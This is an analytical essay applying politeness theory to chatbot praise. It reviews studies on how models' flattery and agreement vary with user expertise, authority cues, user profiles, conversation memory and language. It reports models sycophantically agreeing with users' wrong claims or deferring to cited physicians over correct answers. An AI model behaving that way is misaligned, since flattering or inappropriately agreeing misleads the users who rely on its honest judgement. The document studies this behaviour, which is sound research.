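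Wikipedia's editors elect administrators, who can block other editors and delete articles. Before their election, future administrators were more polite than ordinary editors, with average politeness scores of 0.46 and 0.39. They became less polite after winning, while candidates who lost became more polite. This before-and-after comparison follows the same people, so it is better evidence about power than a comparison between administrators and everyone else.

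On Stack Exchange, people who ask questions depend on those who answer, so the theory predicts that askers will be more polite. They were, and users with a low reputation on the site were slightly more polite than those with a high reputation.

*Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (Soubki, Choi and Rambow, 2024) later analysed about 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Administrators' posts were polite 5% less often than other editors' posts, and experience had a similar effect. Experienced administrators were the least polite group. The table shows average politeness scores from both studies.

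| Comparison | Less powerful writers | More powerful writers |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange: people asking and people answering | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Stack Exchange: askers with low and high reputations | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia: inexperienced ordinary editors and experienced administrators | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Soubki and colleagues describe their effects as generally small. The effect of experience also depended on gender. Experienced men scored 0.34 and inexperienced men 0.41, but women scored almost the same with or without experience, at 0.42 and 0.43. Female administrators, however, scored 0.35, close to the men. The researchers speculate that experienced women may not feel they have a recognised position of power until they hold the title of administrator.

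All these comparisons are about the writer's power, but the prediction for chatbots is about the reader's. In Brown and Levinson's formula, only the difference between the two matters, so promoting the writer should have the same effect as demoting the reader. Neither study tested this by comparing messages to administrators with messages to ordinary editors.

#### Compliments before requests

The 2013 study illustrates "deference", one of its markers of politeness, with a compliment: "Nice work so far on your rewrite." Each request that people rated had two sentences, and the second was the request itself, so a compliment like this one came first. Requests with this marker had an average rating of 0.78, on a scale where the average request scored 0 and the standard deviation was 0.7. Requests with hedges averaged 0.14.

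Raters found a compliment before a request much more polite than a hedge, although the theory treats hedging as the safer choice for a serious threat. This may be because Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues told the raters to imagine that a co-worker had emailed them each request. A co-worker is neither a stranger nor a superior, so Brown and Levinson would expect praise to work well. The theory also predicts that powerful editors would receive fewer compliments and more hedges, but the study doesn't report whether they did.

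The later study can't fill this gap because its program gave each sentence a single label and, following Brown and Levinson, grouped compliments with requests and commands as impositions on the hearer. Ordinary editors produced more impositions than administrators did, but we can't tell from the total whether they gave more compliments or just made more requests.

### Praise for beginners and experts

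The closest test on chat models varies the user's ability. Vennemeyer and colleagues invented users, ranging from five-year-olds to professors, who all submitted the same mixture of right and wrong answers. In maths, chemistry and economics, 67.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to the least able users contained praise, compared with about 51% of those to the most able. For Qwen3 30B, the rate fell from 63.6% to about 52%. GPT-5.4's rate varied little between users, from 55.4% to 60.0%. These figures count praise anywhere in the reply, including remarks such as "That's correct".

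If ability is a fair substitute for power, the results for Claude and Qwen count against the face-giving account, which predicts more praise for powerful users. The results could fit the redress account if hedging increased as praise declined, but the researchers didn't count hedges. GPT-5.4's nearly constant rate matches the training account's prediction.

But ability is only part of power. A chemistry professor depends less on a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry than a schoolchild does, but the schoolchild can reject a reply just as easily.

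Age also complicates the comparison. The five-year-olds are among the least able users in all three subjects, and adults often praise small children to encourage them. A model that has learned this habit would praise the least able group more, even if users' power had no effect on its praise.

Claude may also praise experts less because they deserve less credit for answering easy questions correctly. Wrong answers would be a better test, because neither experts nor beginners would have succeeded. If Claude still praised experts less, merit would be a weaker explanation, although a beginner might deserve some credit for a good attempt.

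The study's data could also help to separate expertise from social position, because the same invented person, with the same job, is an expert in one subject and a novice in another. GPT-5.4 estimated that a mathematics professor would get 99% accuracy in school maths. In chemistry, its estimate was 55% if the user stated their job and 18% if they only revealed it in conversation. If a model gives the professor less praise in maths than in chemistry, relative to other users in each subject, it is probably responding to expertise. If the professor receives unusually little praise in both, social position is a more likely explanation.

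#### Moral arguments and "profound" statements

The differences between users largely disappeared when they made moral arguments or shared statements they considered profound. This is hard to explain with the redress account. Telling a philosophy professor that their moral argument is shallow should be a serious threat to face, and the theory predicts hedging rather than praise for someone of that standing.

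There may have been little room for a difference, though, because Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Flash praised most users in these conversations, whatever their ability. Expertise is also harder to define here. GPT-5.4 predicted that a five-year-old would score at least 55% on profound statements, compared with 8% or less in maths, chemistry and economics. If a model rates a child and an adult as similarly able, there is little reason to expect it to praise them differently.

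How often chatbots praised users excessively also depended on how the users revealed their expertise. Some stated it directly ("I am a math professor"), while others showed it over three to five turns of conversation, for example by asking for help with a university syllabus. Qwen gave excessive praise in 36.2% of replies to the first group and 21.9% to the second. GPT-5.4 also gave the first group excessive praise more often, but Claude and DeepSeek gave it more often to the second. A test of whether power affects praise could therefore give a misleading result if it introduced users in only one way.

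### Giving way to an expert

Researchers have more often tested whether chat models agree with people in authority. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. After each question, they added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a particular answer was correct. The hint gave the same wrong answer whichever person was cited.

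The physician's hint had by far the largest effect. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. The models had evidently learned to distinguish between medical ranks, without instructions on how much weight to give each one.

An earlier paper, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), had reached a different conclusion. According to Joswin and colleagues, it found that claims of expertise changed the rate of sycophancy by no more than 4.4%, and concluded that models respond to the presence of an opinion rather than to the authority behind it. They offer three explanations for the disagreement:

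- **Rank:** The earlier paper described levels of skill, such as being able to work independently on common tasks. "Board-certified physician" is a recognised position.
- **Subject:** The earlier paper paired experts with questions at random, so a junior in machine learning might give an opinion on school biology. The medical study used only medical ranks and medical questions.
- **Speaker:** In the earlier paper, users described their own expertise, which anyone can invent. In the medical study, the hint reported someone else's opinion.

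The first two explanations are plausible. The third is weaker, because *When Truth Is Overridden* also includes third-person descriptions, such as one of a learner who is still getting acquainted with college physics. Another difference between the studies is that the medical hint came after the question, while the earlier paper put the claim of expertise first. Joswin and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so their experiment can't show which caused the difference in results.

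The experiment also doesn't separate rank from knowledge. A physician outranks a first-year student but also knows far more medicine, and neither has any power over the model. Giving more weight to the physician's answer can be sensible, even though that answer was wrong in this experiment.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, took the model's uncertainty into account. They asked seven models the same medical, economics and business questions many times to see how consistently each model answered. They then suggested a different answer and asked the model to choose between the two. Even when the suggestion was worded neutrally, models switched much more often if their earlier answers had varied. On economics questions, they switched in 37.6% of these cases on average, compared with 10.1% when they had always given the same answer.

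Authority generally added to this effect, making models more likely to switch when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists than when it was neutral. On economics questions, authority made Mistral and Qwen more likely to abandon even answers they had given consistently, but for GPT-5.4 it changed only how switching rose with uncertainty. The physician and the economists were again third parties whom the user mentioned, so the study doesn't show how models treat a user who has authority.

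Guo and colleagues compare their results with two reasons people conform: to keep the peace, or because they think someone else knows better. Only the first reason involves face. A model that changes its answer because a physician disagrees may simply be treating the physician's opinion as evidence.

One experiment comes a little closer to testing power as command. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of the same model rate film reviews, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. When one copy was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the leader in only 24%. A team leader can give orders, but this one was also an expert, so the experiment can't separate the effect of authority from that of expertise. When Barkett paired a stronger model with a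 weaker one and gave the weaker model the senior title, each moved towards the other's rating about 75% of the time.

None of these studies measured praise, and a chatbot can defer to an expert without praising them. The accuracy figures in the medical study come from the probability that a model assigned to each answer, not from written replies. The researchers also had the models write out their reasoning, but examined it for mistakes and deference, not compliments. Agreement may even reduce the need for praise. If the café user says that an experienced accountant approved the four-month estimate and the chatbot accepts it, the reply contains no criticism to soften. The redress account then predicts less praise, even if the chatbot is deferring to the accountant.

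### Varying power and nothing else

A proper test would change the user's power to reward, command or dismiss the chatbot while keeping their expertise the same. *You might want to tone down your advice* (2024) describes an experiment with people that varied rank and experience separately, so it could distinguish an expert subordinate from an inexperienced boss. In it, 86 French speakers continued short written exchanges in which one person advised another, choosing from options that ranged from indirect suggestions to direct orders. The adviser was experienced, inexperienced or neither in particular, and was the other person's superior, subordinate or equal.

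To test a chatbot, researchers could write several versions of a message in which a user presents the same café plan and says they have never run a business. In one version, the user could add that they are choosing which chatbot their employer will buy, which gives them the power to reward. In another, they could be responsible for the chatbot's standing instructions, and so able to command it. In a third, they could be deciding whether to cancel their subscription. A control message could give the same power to someone else, such as the user's sister, who is choosing a chatbot for her employer. This would keep the subject and most of the wording the same without giving the user any more power.

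The test would need at least three levels of power, because the redress account predicts that praise will rise and then fall as power increases. It would also need a version of the plan with nothing to criticise, since only the face-giving account predicts that power will increase praise in that case. The messages should be neutral in tone, because a threat to cancel may sound angry, and a model might respond to the anger rather than the power.

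Researchers should count compliments in the first sentence and hedges throughout the reply, and check whether the reply mentions the four-month problem. A chatbot might praise the most powerful users less because it hedges instead, or because it doesn't tell them what is wrong with the plan.

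## Does praise depend on closeness, language and culture?

In Brown and Levinson's formula, social distance adds to the weight of a threat, so a chatbot should be blunter with a familiar user than with a stranger. Research on people supports the effect of distance less clearly than the effect of power. Chat models often become more agreeable when they have information about a user, but the researchers who found this measured validation, hedging and agreement, not praise.

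### Strangers, acquaintances and friends

The linguist Nessa Wolfson collected compliments from everyday American conversation and found that they were more common between acquaintances, such as co-workers and casual friends, than between strangers or intimates. She called this pattern the "bulge". She argued that strangers and intimates know where they stand with each other, while acquaintances are less sure and use compliments to build the relationship.

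The redress account predicts a similar bulge for a different reason. Suppose the café plan has a small flaw (imposition 2) and the user has a little power (2). On the invented scale used earlier, a close friend (distance 1) brings the total to 5, which calls for a blunt remark. Distances of 2 to 4 give totals of 6 to 8, which call for praise. A complete stranger (distance 5) brings the total to 9, which calls for a hedge.

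But Wolfson counted all kinds of compliments, including those on appearance, ability and possessions, whether or not a criticism followed. The finding therefore fits the idea that praise builds relationships at least as well as the idea that it softens criticism. It is hard to reconcile with Lim's version of the face-giving account, because Lim's formula predicts the most approval for intimates. Lim's students did show more approval to people they knew well, but a classmate or professor can be familiar without being an intimate.

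Some friendly talk doesn't follow the bulge. Boxer (1993), in *Social distance and speech behaviour*, studied indirect complaints, which are made to someone who isn't to blame and often draw sympathy. These were almost as common between strangers as between friends, so Boxer rejected Wolfson's theory. Wolfson could still be right about praise, since Boxer's evidence concerns complaints rather than compliments. For chatbots, this means validation and praise could vary with closeness in different ways.

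Closeness can mean familiarity or affection. In *Politeness theory and Shakespeare's four major tragedies*, Brown and Gilman (1989) separated the two by searching *Hamlet*, *King Lear*, *Macbeth* and *Othello* for pairs of speeches that differed in power, distance or the seriousness of the act. (This Brown is the psychologist Roger Brown, not Penelope Brown.) They chose the tragedies partly because the soliloquies show what characters privately feel about each other.

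Power and seriousness affected politeness as the theory predicts, but distance did not. How closely two characters dealt with each other made little or no difference, while affection made a large one. Characters were more polite to people they liked, and became less polite as they liked them less. If closeness means affection, this is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

The evidence comes from one playwright's dialogue and concerns politeness as a whole. But chatbot users can easily show familiarity without affection, or affection without familiarity. One user might spend a year sending curt requests for spreadsheet formulas, while another begins their first conversation with "You're wonderful, thank you!" If models have learned the pattern Brown and Gilman found, the newcomer should get the more polite reply.

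### What a user profile changes

A chatbot may have a written profile of the user, or a record of earlier conversations. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini, with and without a profile. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, which were 500 short character sketches based on randomly combined traits such as age, job, education and personality. Each model answered a question once without a profile and once with a random one, and received no instructions on how to use it.

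Another model, GPT-4o mini, compared the two replies and chose the one that showed more of a given behaviour. If profiles made no difference, it should have chosen the reply written with a profile about 50% of the time. The table shows how often it chose that reply for 250 requests for personal advice and 250 conflicts in which a Reddit forum had blamed the user.

| Task | More validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's framing |
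|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |

These percentages show how often the profile made a reply warmer or more hedged, but not by how much. Some results also differed from the averages. For advice, profiles had no detectable effect on validation from DeepSeek V3.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the advice task, models with a profile were gentler in tone but more likely to challenge the user's view of the problem. Kelley and Riedl suggest that the profile gave the models grounds to diagnose the problem differently. For example, if the café user asked how to fit more baking into the day, a model told that the user was a perfectionist might reply that the real problem was a reluctance to delegate.

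The redress account predicts that models will soften their replies more when they challenge the user more. But in the moral conflicts, profiles increased validation and hedging almost as much without making models challenge the user's framing more or blame the user more. A greater threat to face therefore can't fully explain the softer tone.

Brown and Levinson's formula predicts less hedging if a profile reduces distance, but these models hedged more. A profile provides information about someone without creating a relationship, just as a doctor who has read a new patient's notes is still a stranger to that patient. A profile can also make a criticism more serious. "The plan leaves you nothing in reserve" is harder to hear for someone whose profile describes them as anxious and out of work.

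#### Debates with a user

The effect on the models' opinions differed in debates. Each model argued for a position the researchers had assigned, such as the claim that biofuel is a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions, and the simulated user then strongly agreed or disagreed. The reply written with a profile was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons (72.6% when the user disagreed and 68.1% when they agreed).

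In a separate check on one Qwen model, adding neutral text instead of a profile had no effect, but basic demographic details alone made the model more open. The models were evidently responding to information about the user rather than to a longer prompt. They were also more open with users whose profiles suggested a desire for validation, as expected if models adjust to a user's wish for approval.

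Profiles had less effect in longer arguments. When two copies of a Qwen model debated for ten rounds, a profile of the challenger did not make the defender significantly more likely to switch sides, but the defender switched more often when the challenger built its arguments around invented personal experience.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast between advice and debate to the model's role. They argue that an adviser is supposed to be critical, while a peer tries to preserve common ground, and that a profile strengthens whichever tendency goes with the role. But they used different tasks and measures for each role, so the contrast could instead come from the difference between discussing someone's life and discussing biofuel. Asking a model to assess the same café plan, as a business adviser in one version and as a friend in another, would separate the effect of the role from that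 of the subject.

### Conversation history and memory

Real conversations resemble a relationship more than a random profile does. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, and each student sent it 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave each student's conversation to five models and asked them about ten everyday conflicts in which users of a Reddit forum had blamed the poster.

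In another version, the models received a memory profile summarising what the conversation had revealed about the student, along with a request to personalise the reply. A reply counted as agreement if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the agreement rate with no context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | Agreement without context | Change with conversation | Change with memory profile |
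|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In Brown and Levinson's theory, speakers leave a criticism out when the threat to the hearer's face is most serious, so a chatbot should do this less often with a familiar user. Most of these models instead left criticism out more often when they had information about the user. GPT 5.1 was an exception, which shows that a model can have this information without becoming more agreeable.

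Familiarity doesn't convincingly explain the increases either. If a shared history made the models treat someone as a friend, the full conversation should have had at least as much effect as a summary of it. But the summary had a much larger effect on Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain and colleagues suggest that the request to personalise may have mattered more than the context.

Generated conversations with no details about the user also increased agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In the two models the team checked for this, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, agreement did not depend on how accurately the model had inferred the student's personality.

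The scoring would have missed praise that came before a criticism. "It was kind of you to invite everyone, but you were wrong to read her messages" includes a compliment but would be scored as no agreement because it identifies a fault. The models also had to answer in 75 words or fewer, which left little room for compliments.

#### A profile just before the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how personal information about a user affects 14 models. Invented users made claims that often called for correction, and the researchers measured how often a model agreed when it should have objected. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini.

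A profile of a different user made little difference. Kelley and Riedl's random profiles did have an effect, but in the moral conflicts they changed the tone of replies and not the judgement. A model may become gentler with anyone it has a description of, but more willing to accept a doubtful claim only when the description fits the claim.

The researchers also put long conversations before the message. Conversations about a user's life raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different user. Conversations about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points, so the increase that Jain and colleagues found with impersonal text doesn't occur with every kind of text or every set of models.

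A one-paragraph profile of someone thus had more effect than a long conversation with them, which is the reverse of how people become close. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. When that conversation was the user's own, adding the profile raised agreement by only 1.8 points. A model's reaction to personal information seems to depend more on where the information appears and whether it is relevant than on anything like length of acquaintance.

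The user's attitude to disagreement mattered more than the profile. When models had no personal information about the user, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to correction and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. This fits the theory, because criticism is a smaller imposition when it is welcome. It also suggests that a test of closeness should keep the user's openness constant, since a friendly history may make a user seem more open to correction.

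### What the theory predicts about cultures

Brown and Levinson argued that distance, power and imposition matter in every society, but that their usual levels differ. Where people treat most others as familiar and regard small criticisms as minor, the typical threat is light, and everyday politeness relies on approval and fellowship. Their example is the western United States. Politeness relies more on restraint in societies where people see greater distances and differences in power, and here their example is Japan, at least as the British see it.

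The main criticism of the café plan scored 7 earlier (2+2+3), which called for praise. In a society where distance and power each rated one point higher, the same criticism would score 9 and call for a hedge. The redress account therefore predicts that the same criticism will open with praise less often in Japanese than in American English. The training account predicts that praise will depend on the text and ratings a model learned from in each language. If most of these are in English, American habits of praise could appear in every language.

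Counting compliments may not be a fair way to compare politeness across cultures, because compliments don't serve the same purpose everywhere. Some researchers have found that compliments in Japanese and Chinese can express deference and so increase distance, although others dispute this for Chinese. A researcher who counted every compliment as positive politeness could therefore mistake deference for warmth.

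Even two varieties of English differ in how strong a compliment sounds. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked 49 people in Britain and the United States to interpret remarks such as "You've been very helpful." Compared with the Americans, the British participants took "very" to be stronger. They took "quite" to be weaker, but only with negative words such as "boring".

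To test whether politeness caused the difference, Machino and colleagues had a narrator state the same facts, which removed any reason for tact. The difference between the countries disappeared for "very" but remained for "quite". They also built a mathematical model of how listeners interpret such remarks. Its predictions improved when the words could have different meanings in each country, but not when politeness could matter more in one country than the other. A British user might therefore hear "quite a difficult timeline" as a milder warning than an American would, even if both expected the same amount of tact.

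### Chat models in other languages

The language of a message can change how readily a model agrees. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, took 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism from an existing set of tweets. They told three models, now several generations old, that a friend held each opinion, and asked each model whether it agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the English prompts into five other languages. The table gives the share of replies that agreed.

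| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

Claude and GPT-4o mini both agreed most often in Arabic. Claude also disagreed more often in Arabic, in 27% of replies compared with 4% in English. It took sides more often overall, so its higher rate of agreement doesn't necessarily show more deference. GPT-4o mini is a better example of increased agreement, since it disagreed in 11% of its English replies but never in Arabic.

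Culture probably doesn't explain some of the other differences. Gemini agreed 35% of the time in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese, a much larger gap than one would expect from the manners of their speakers. Aldahlawi and colleagues suggest that the training data differ between languages, and that measures against sycophancy work better in English. Either explanation fits the training account. The opinions also belonged to a friend, so disagreeing threatened the user's face only indirectly.

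*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from Chinese companies (Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite) on 12,165 yes-or-no questions based on real Chinese web searches. When the user stated a false belief, the share of correct answers fell in five of the six combinations of model and setting, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

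The models could answer only "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and some moved to "uncertain" instead of adopting the user's mistake. When DeepSeek answered without first writing out its reasoning, 12.1% of its correct answers became wrong and 18.4% became uncertain. Liu and colleagues say that moving to "uncertain" could be a way of softening disagreement, as face theory describes, though they do not suggest that the models intend to protect anyone's face.

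All three models became uncertain less often when they reasoned first. The user's belief was the same with and without reasoning, so the threat to face can't explain that change. The experiment also had no English version, so it doesn't show whether Chinese models or Chinese prompts produce more of this hedging than others.

Some forms of politeness have no close equivalent in English. *We Politely Insist* (2025) examines taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. For example, a taxi driver may tell a passenger there is no need to pay, and the passenger is expected to insist. The paper introduces a test of 450 role-play scenarios, which native speakers checked, and shows that models' behaviour changes with the language, the cultural setting and the gender of the people involved.

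A model that didn't recognise the ritual could respond to the wrong threat. For example, if the café user called their own plan worthless out of modesty, a long, comforting reply would treat good manners as distress. The scenarios test whether models recognise and follow the custom, not how often they praise the user.

Researchers do not appear to have compared how often chat models praise users in different languages. Vennemeyer and colleagues' formula for scoring praise is the nearest thing to a ready-made method for doing so. The team notes that cultures differ in how often people praise each other and in whether they praise effort or results, and it made the formula adjustable so that others could fit it to local norms. Both teachers who checked the team's judgements were American. The team's standard could rate praise in a Japanese reply as excessive when it would seem ordinary in Japan,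 or as acceptable when it would seem gushing.

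## Can a theory of rational speakers explain a model's words?

Even if a chatbot's praise matched Brown and Levinson's predictions, their explanation might not apply to it, because they worked out what a person would do. Their idealised speaker, the Model Person, has a positive and a negative face and can reason from a goal to the best means of reaching it. The Model Person also has a selfish reason to be polite because, as Watts explains, threatening other people's face puts one's own at risk. For example, a guest who mocks the cook's dinner may have their own cooking mocked in return.

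It is debatable whether a chat model has any of these features. Companies give their models a character, and a chatbot will often apologise when a user calls its advice useless, so its replies present something like a public image. It is much less clear that anything in the model wants others to respect that image. The café user could answer a harsh reply with insults, but a chatbot that keeps no record of the quarrel would lose little. The company could lose a customer, but nobody there chose the chatbot's words.

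Reasoning is the easiest of the three features to defend, because a model that writes out its working first can consider how to break bad news. But when a model skips that step and opens with "What a fantastic plan!", there is no sign that it reasoned from a goal to the praise.

### People don't always calculate either

People can also be polite automatically. Terkourafi traces this objection to Brown and Levinson back to the linguist Sachiko Ide, who in 1989 distinguished "volition" from "discernment". Volition is the politeness Brown and Levinson describe, in which a speaker actively chooses the wording that best serves their intention. In discernment, a speaker is polite without working out on the spot how to avoid damaging anyone's face. For example, a shop assistant who wishes the hundredth customer of the day a good afternoon is probably not weighing distance, power and imposition.

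People do sometimes calculate which polite form will work best. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* describes an experiment with an artificial language that separated how well a polite form worked from how common it was. In the baseline condition, speakers favoured the form that worked better. The paper models politeness as a mixture of such calculation and conformity to what others say. A chatbot's "Great question!" could be purely conventional, as many people's polite phrases are.

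Some critics object to any reliance on intentions in the theory. Rudick and Dick McGeough (2019), in *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness*, explain that Brown and Levinson assume a hearer can work out what a speaker intended. The communication scholar Robert Arundale argues instead that people settle what counts as polite together as they talk. Brown and Levinson partly anticipated this objection, admitting in 1987 that interaction has properties beyond those of the individuals in it and that their models were ill-suited to handling those properties.

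If Arundale is right, a chatbot's lack of intentions matters less, because the café user's response helps determine whether the reply was polite. But this defence undermines Brown and Levinson's predictions about when praise should appear, because those predictions depend on a speaker who estimates the threat in advance.

### The user has face, whatever wrote the reply

The objection applies only to the chatbot's side of the conversation. The café user has a self-image to protect, and may respond to a compliment much as they would if a person had written it. Penelope Brown's *Politeness strategies and the attribution of intentions* (1995) starts from the idea that people are unusually prone to attribute goals and intentions to each other and to nonhuman things.

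B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested how people respond to flattery from a computer in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997). Their 41 participants worked on a task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback: praise they believed reflected their performance, praise they knew had nothing to do with it, or neutral feedback. The people who knew the praise was empty still felt better than those who got neutral feedback, and they thought more highly of the computer and of their own performance. They responded much like the people who believed the praise was sincere.

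The study was small, but it shows that praise can please someone even when its source has no face and no opinion of them. The face-giving account depends on this effect. The study supports the redress account less strongly, because it compared praise with neutral feedback and did not test whether praise made criticism easier to take.

Users may also be less suspicious of a chatbot than of a person. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people generally don't see praise from AI as strategic, and that praise loses its benefits when it seems manipulative. A colleague who compliments the café plan might want a job there, but if users assume that a chatbot wants nothing, its compliments could soften criticism quite well. Too much praise could still sound hollow.

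### Copying people who did weigh face

A model could follow the pattern of human politeness without having a human reason for it, because it learned from the writing of people who cared what others thought of them. On this view, Brown and Levinson's theory explains why those people wrote politely, and the chatbot reproduces the pattern.

If so, a model should show the pattern before anyone trains it to be a pleasant assistant. Zhao and Hawkins compared two large models before and after that training, using the scenarios in which a speaker chooses how to describe work worth between zero and three hearts. The table shows how closely each model's choices matched people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The Pearson figures come from the conference version of the study, *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*.

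| Model | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after | Pearson correlation before | Pearson correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Most of the match was there before the assistant training, which supports the idea of copying. The training improved it further, especially for the larger Llama model. A much smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, improved only from a rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.17. The small model often failed to do the multiple-choice task at all, so its low scores may be weak evidence about politeness.

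These scenarios gave the models the quality of the work and, in most cases, the speaker's goal. The café user's message includes neither. A chatbot has to recognise the four-month problem and judge how much it matters before it can copy what a tactful friend would say. If it misses the problem, it may copy only the friend's enthusiasm.

Copying should also be less reliable where people have left no good example. Plenty of text shows how employees speak carefully to managers and doctors speak gently to patients, but there was little to show how to speak to someone who can delete the conversation, relies on the speaker's expertise and has talked about their marriage. A model might treat the café user as a customer in one reply and as a patient in the next.

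### Wording that survived because it suited people

Preference training is another way a model could acquire tact without having face. A flower's colour attracts bees without the plant intending it. We can explain the colour both by what it does for the plant and by how natural selection produced it, and the two explanations are compatible. Similarly, "A corner site near the station is a great choice" might soften the criticism that follows, and be there because raters preferred replies that softened criticism.

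The redress account would then explain what the praise does, while the training account would explain how the model came to use it. The two accounts conflict only if training produced a general habit of praise.

Training on raters' choices can teach a model to use praise as redress only if raters value praise more when a reply contains something unwelcome. Suppose they choose the version with opening praise 65% of the time when criticism follows and 50% of the time when none does. Training on those choices would favour redress. If they choose it 55% of the time in both cases, training would favour a general habit of opening with praise. The studies of what raters prefer did not separate replies in this way.

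A reply that criticizes someone else's café plan doesn't threaten a paid rater's own face. The rater can only guess how the user would feel, or judge whether the reply sounds considerate. The same criticism does threaten the face of the user whose plan it is, and who may click thumbs-down in response. User ratings could therefore teach a model more about softening bad news than paid raters' ratings do, but they could also teach it to leave the bad news out. When another language model grades the replies, the original objection applies to the grader too, because we have the same reason to doubt that it has face.

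### A formula for polite speech

Besides copying tactful wording, a model might internally represent the conflict between telling the truth and being kind, and resolve it anew in each reply. Researchers need a precise description of that conflict to look for this.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, provide one. They model a speaker who wants to be informative, to be kind, and to appear to be a certain mixture of the two. The speaker gives each possible phrase a score:

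score = (a × informativeness) + (b × kindness) + (c × appearance) − cost

The weights a, b and c show how much the speaker cares about each goal. The other terms have exact meanings:

- **Informativeness** is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener will guess the speaker's true opinion.
- **Kindness** is the rating that the listener will, on average, think their work received.
- **Appearance** is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener will see in the speaker the mixture of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.
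- **Cost** is higher for longer phrases.

The probability that a speaker chooses a phrase is proportional to e^(α × score), so the phrase with the highest score is the most likely choice but not a certain one. A larger α means a more consistent preference for that phrase.

The listener in this model also considers the speaker's motives. If Karen calls Jenny's poem "amazing", Jenny may suspect that Karen is just being nice, but if Karen calls it "terrible", Jenny can be fairly sure that she means it. "It wasn't terrible" leaves Jenny less sure how good the poem is, but suggests that Karen is trying to be both honest and kind.

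#### "Bad" or "wasn't terrible"?

Suppose Karen thinks the poem deserves no hearts and wants to be both informative and kind. Yoon and colleagues estimated that people with both goals give a weight of 0.36 to informativeness, 0.11 to kindness and 0.54 to appearance. The table uses those weights, but the listener's beliefs and the costs are invented.

| | "It was bad" | "It wasn't terrible" |
|---|---|---|
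| Probability that Jenny guesses zero hearts | 50% | 25% |
| Hearts that Jenny expects on average | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Probability that Jenny sees the intended mixture of honesty and kindness | 20% | 50% |
| Informativeness × 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Kindness × 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Appearance × 0.54 | −0.87 | −0.37 |
| Cost | 0 | −0.10 |
| **Score** | **−1.05** | **−0.84** |

"It wasn't terrible" has the higher score. With α set to 4, Karen would choose it about 70% of the time if these were her only options. Without the appearance term, the scores would be −0.18 for "bad" and −0.47 for "wasn't terrible", and Karen would usually choose "bad".

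Yoon and colleagues tested the formula on 202 people, who each chose phrases for 12 scenarios covering every combination of four ratings and three goals. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in their choices, compared with 96% for a version without kindness and 92% for one without appearance. But a stricter comparison, which penalises unnecessary flexibility, favoured the full formula over the next best version by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full formula reproduced people's strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when they wanted to be both honest and kind about the worst work.

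This makes the objection about the Model Person harder to dismiss. Appearance had the largest weight under all three goals, even though the instructions never mentioned it. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it may reflect an effort to save one's own face. The part of the formula that explains the most about human tact therefore seems the least likely to apply to a chatbot.

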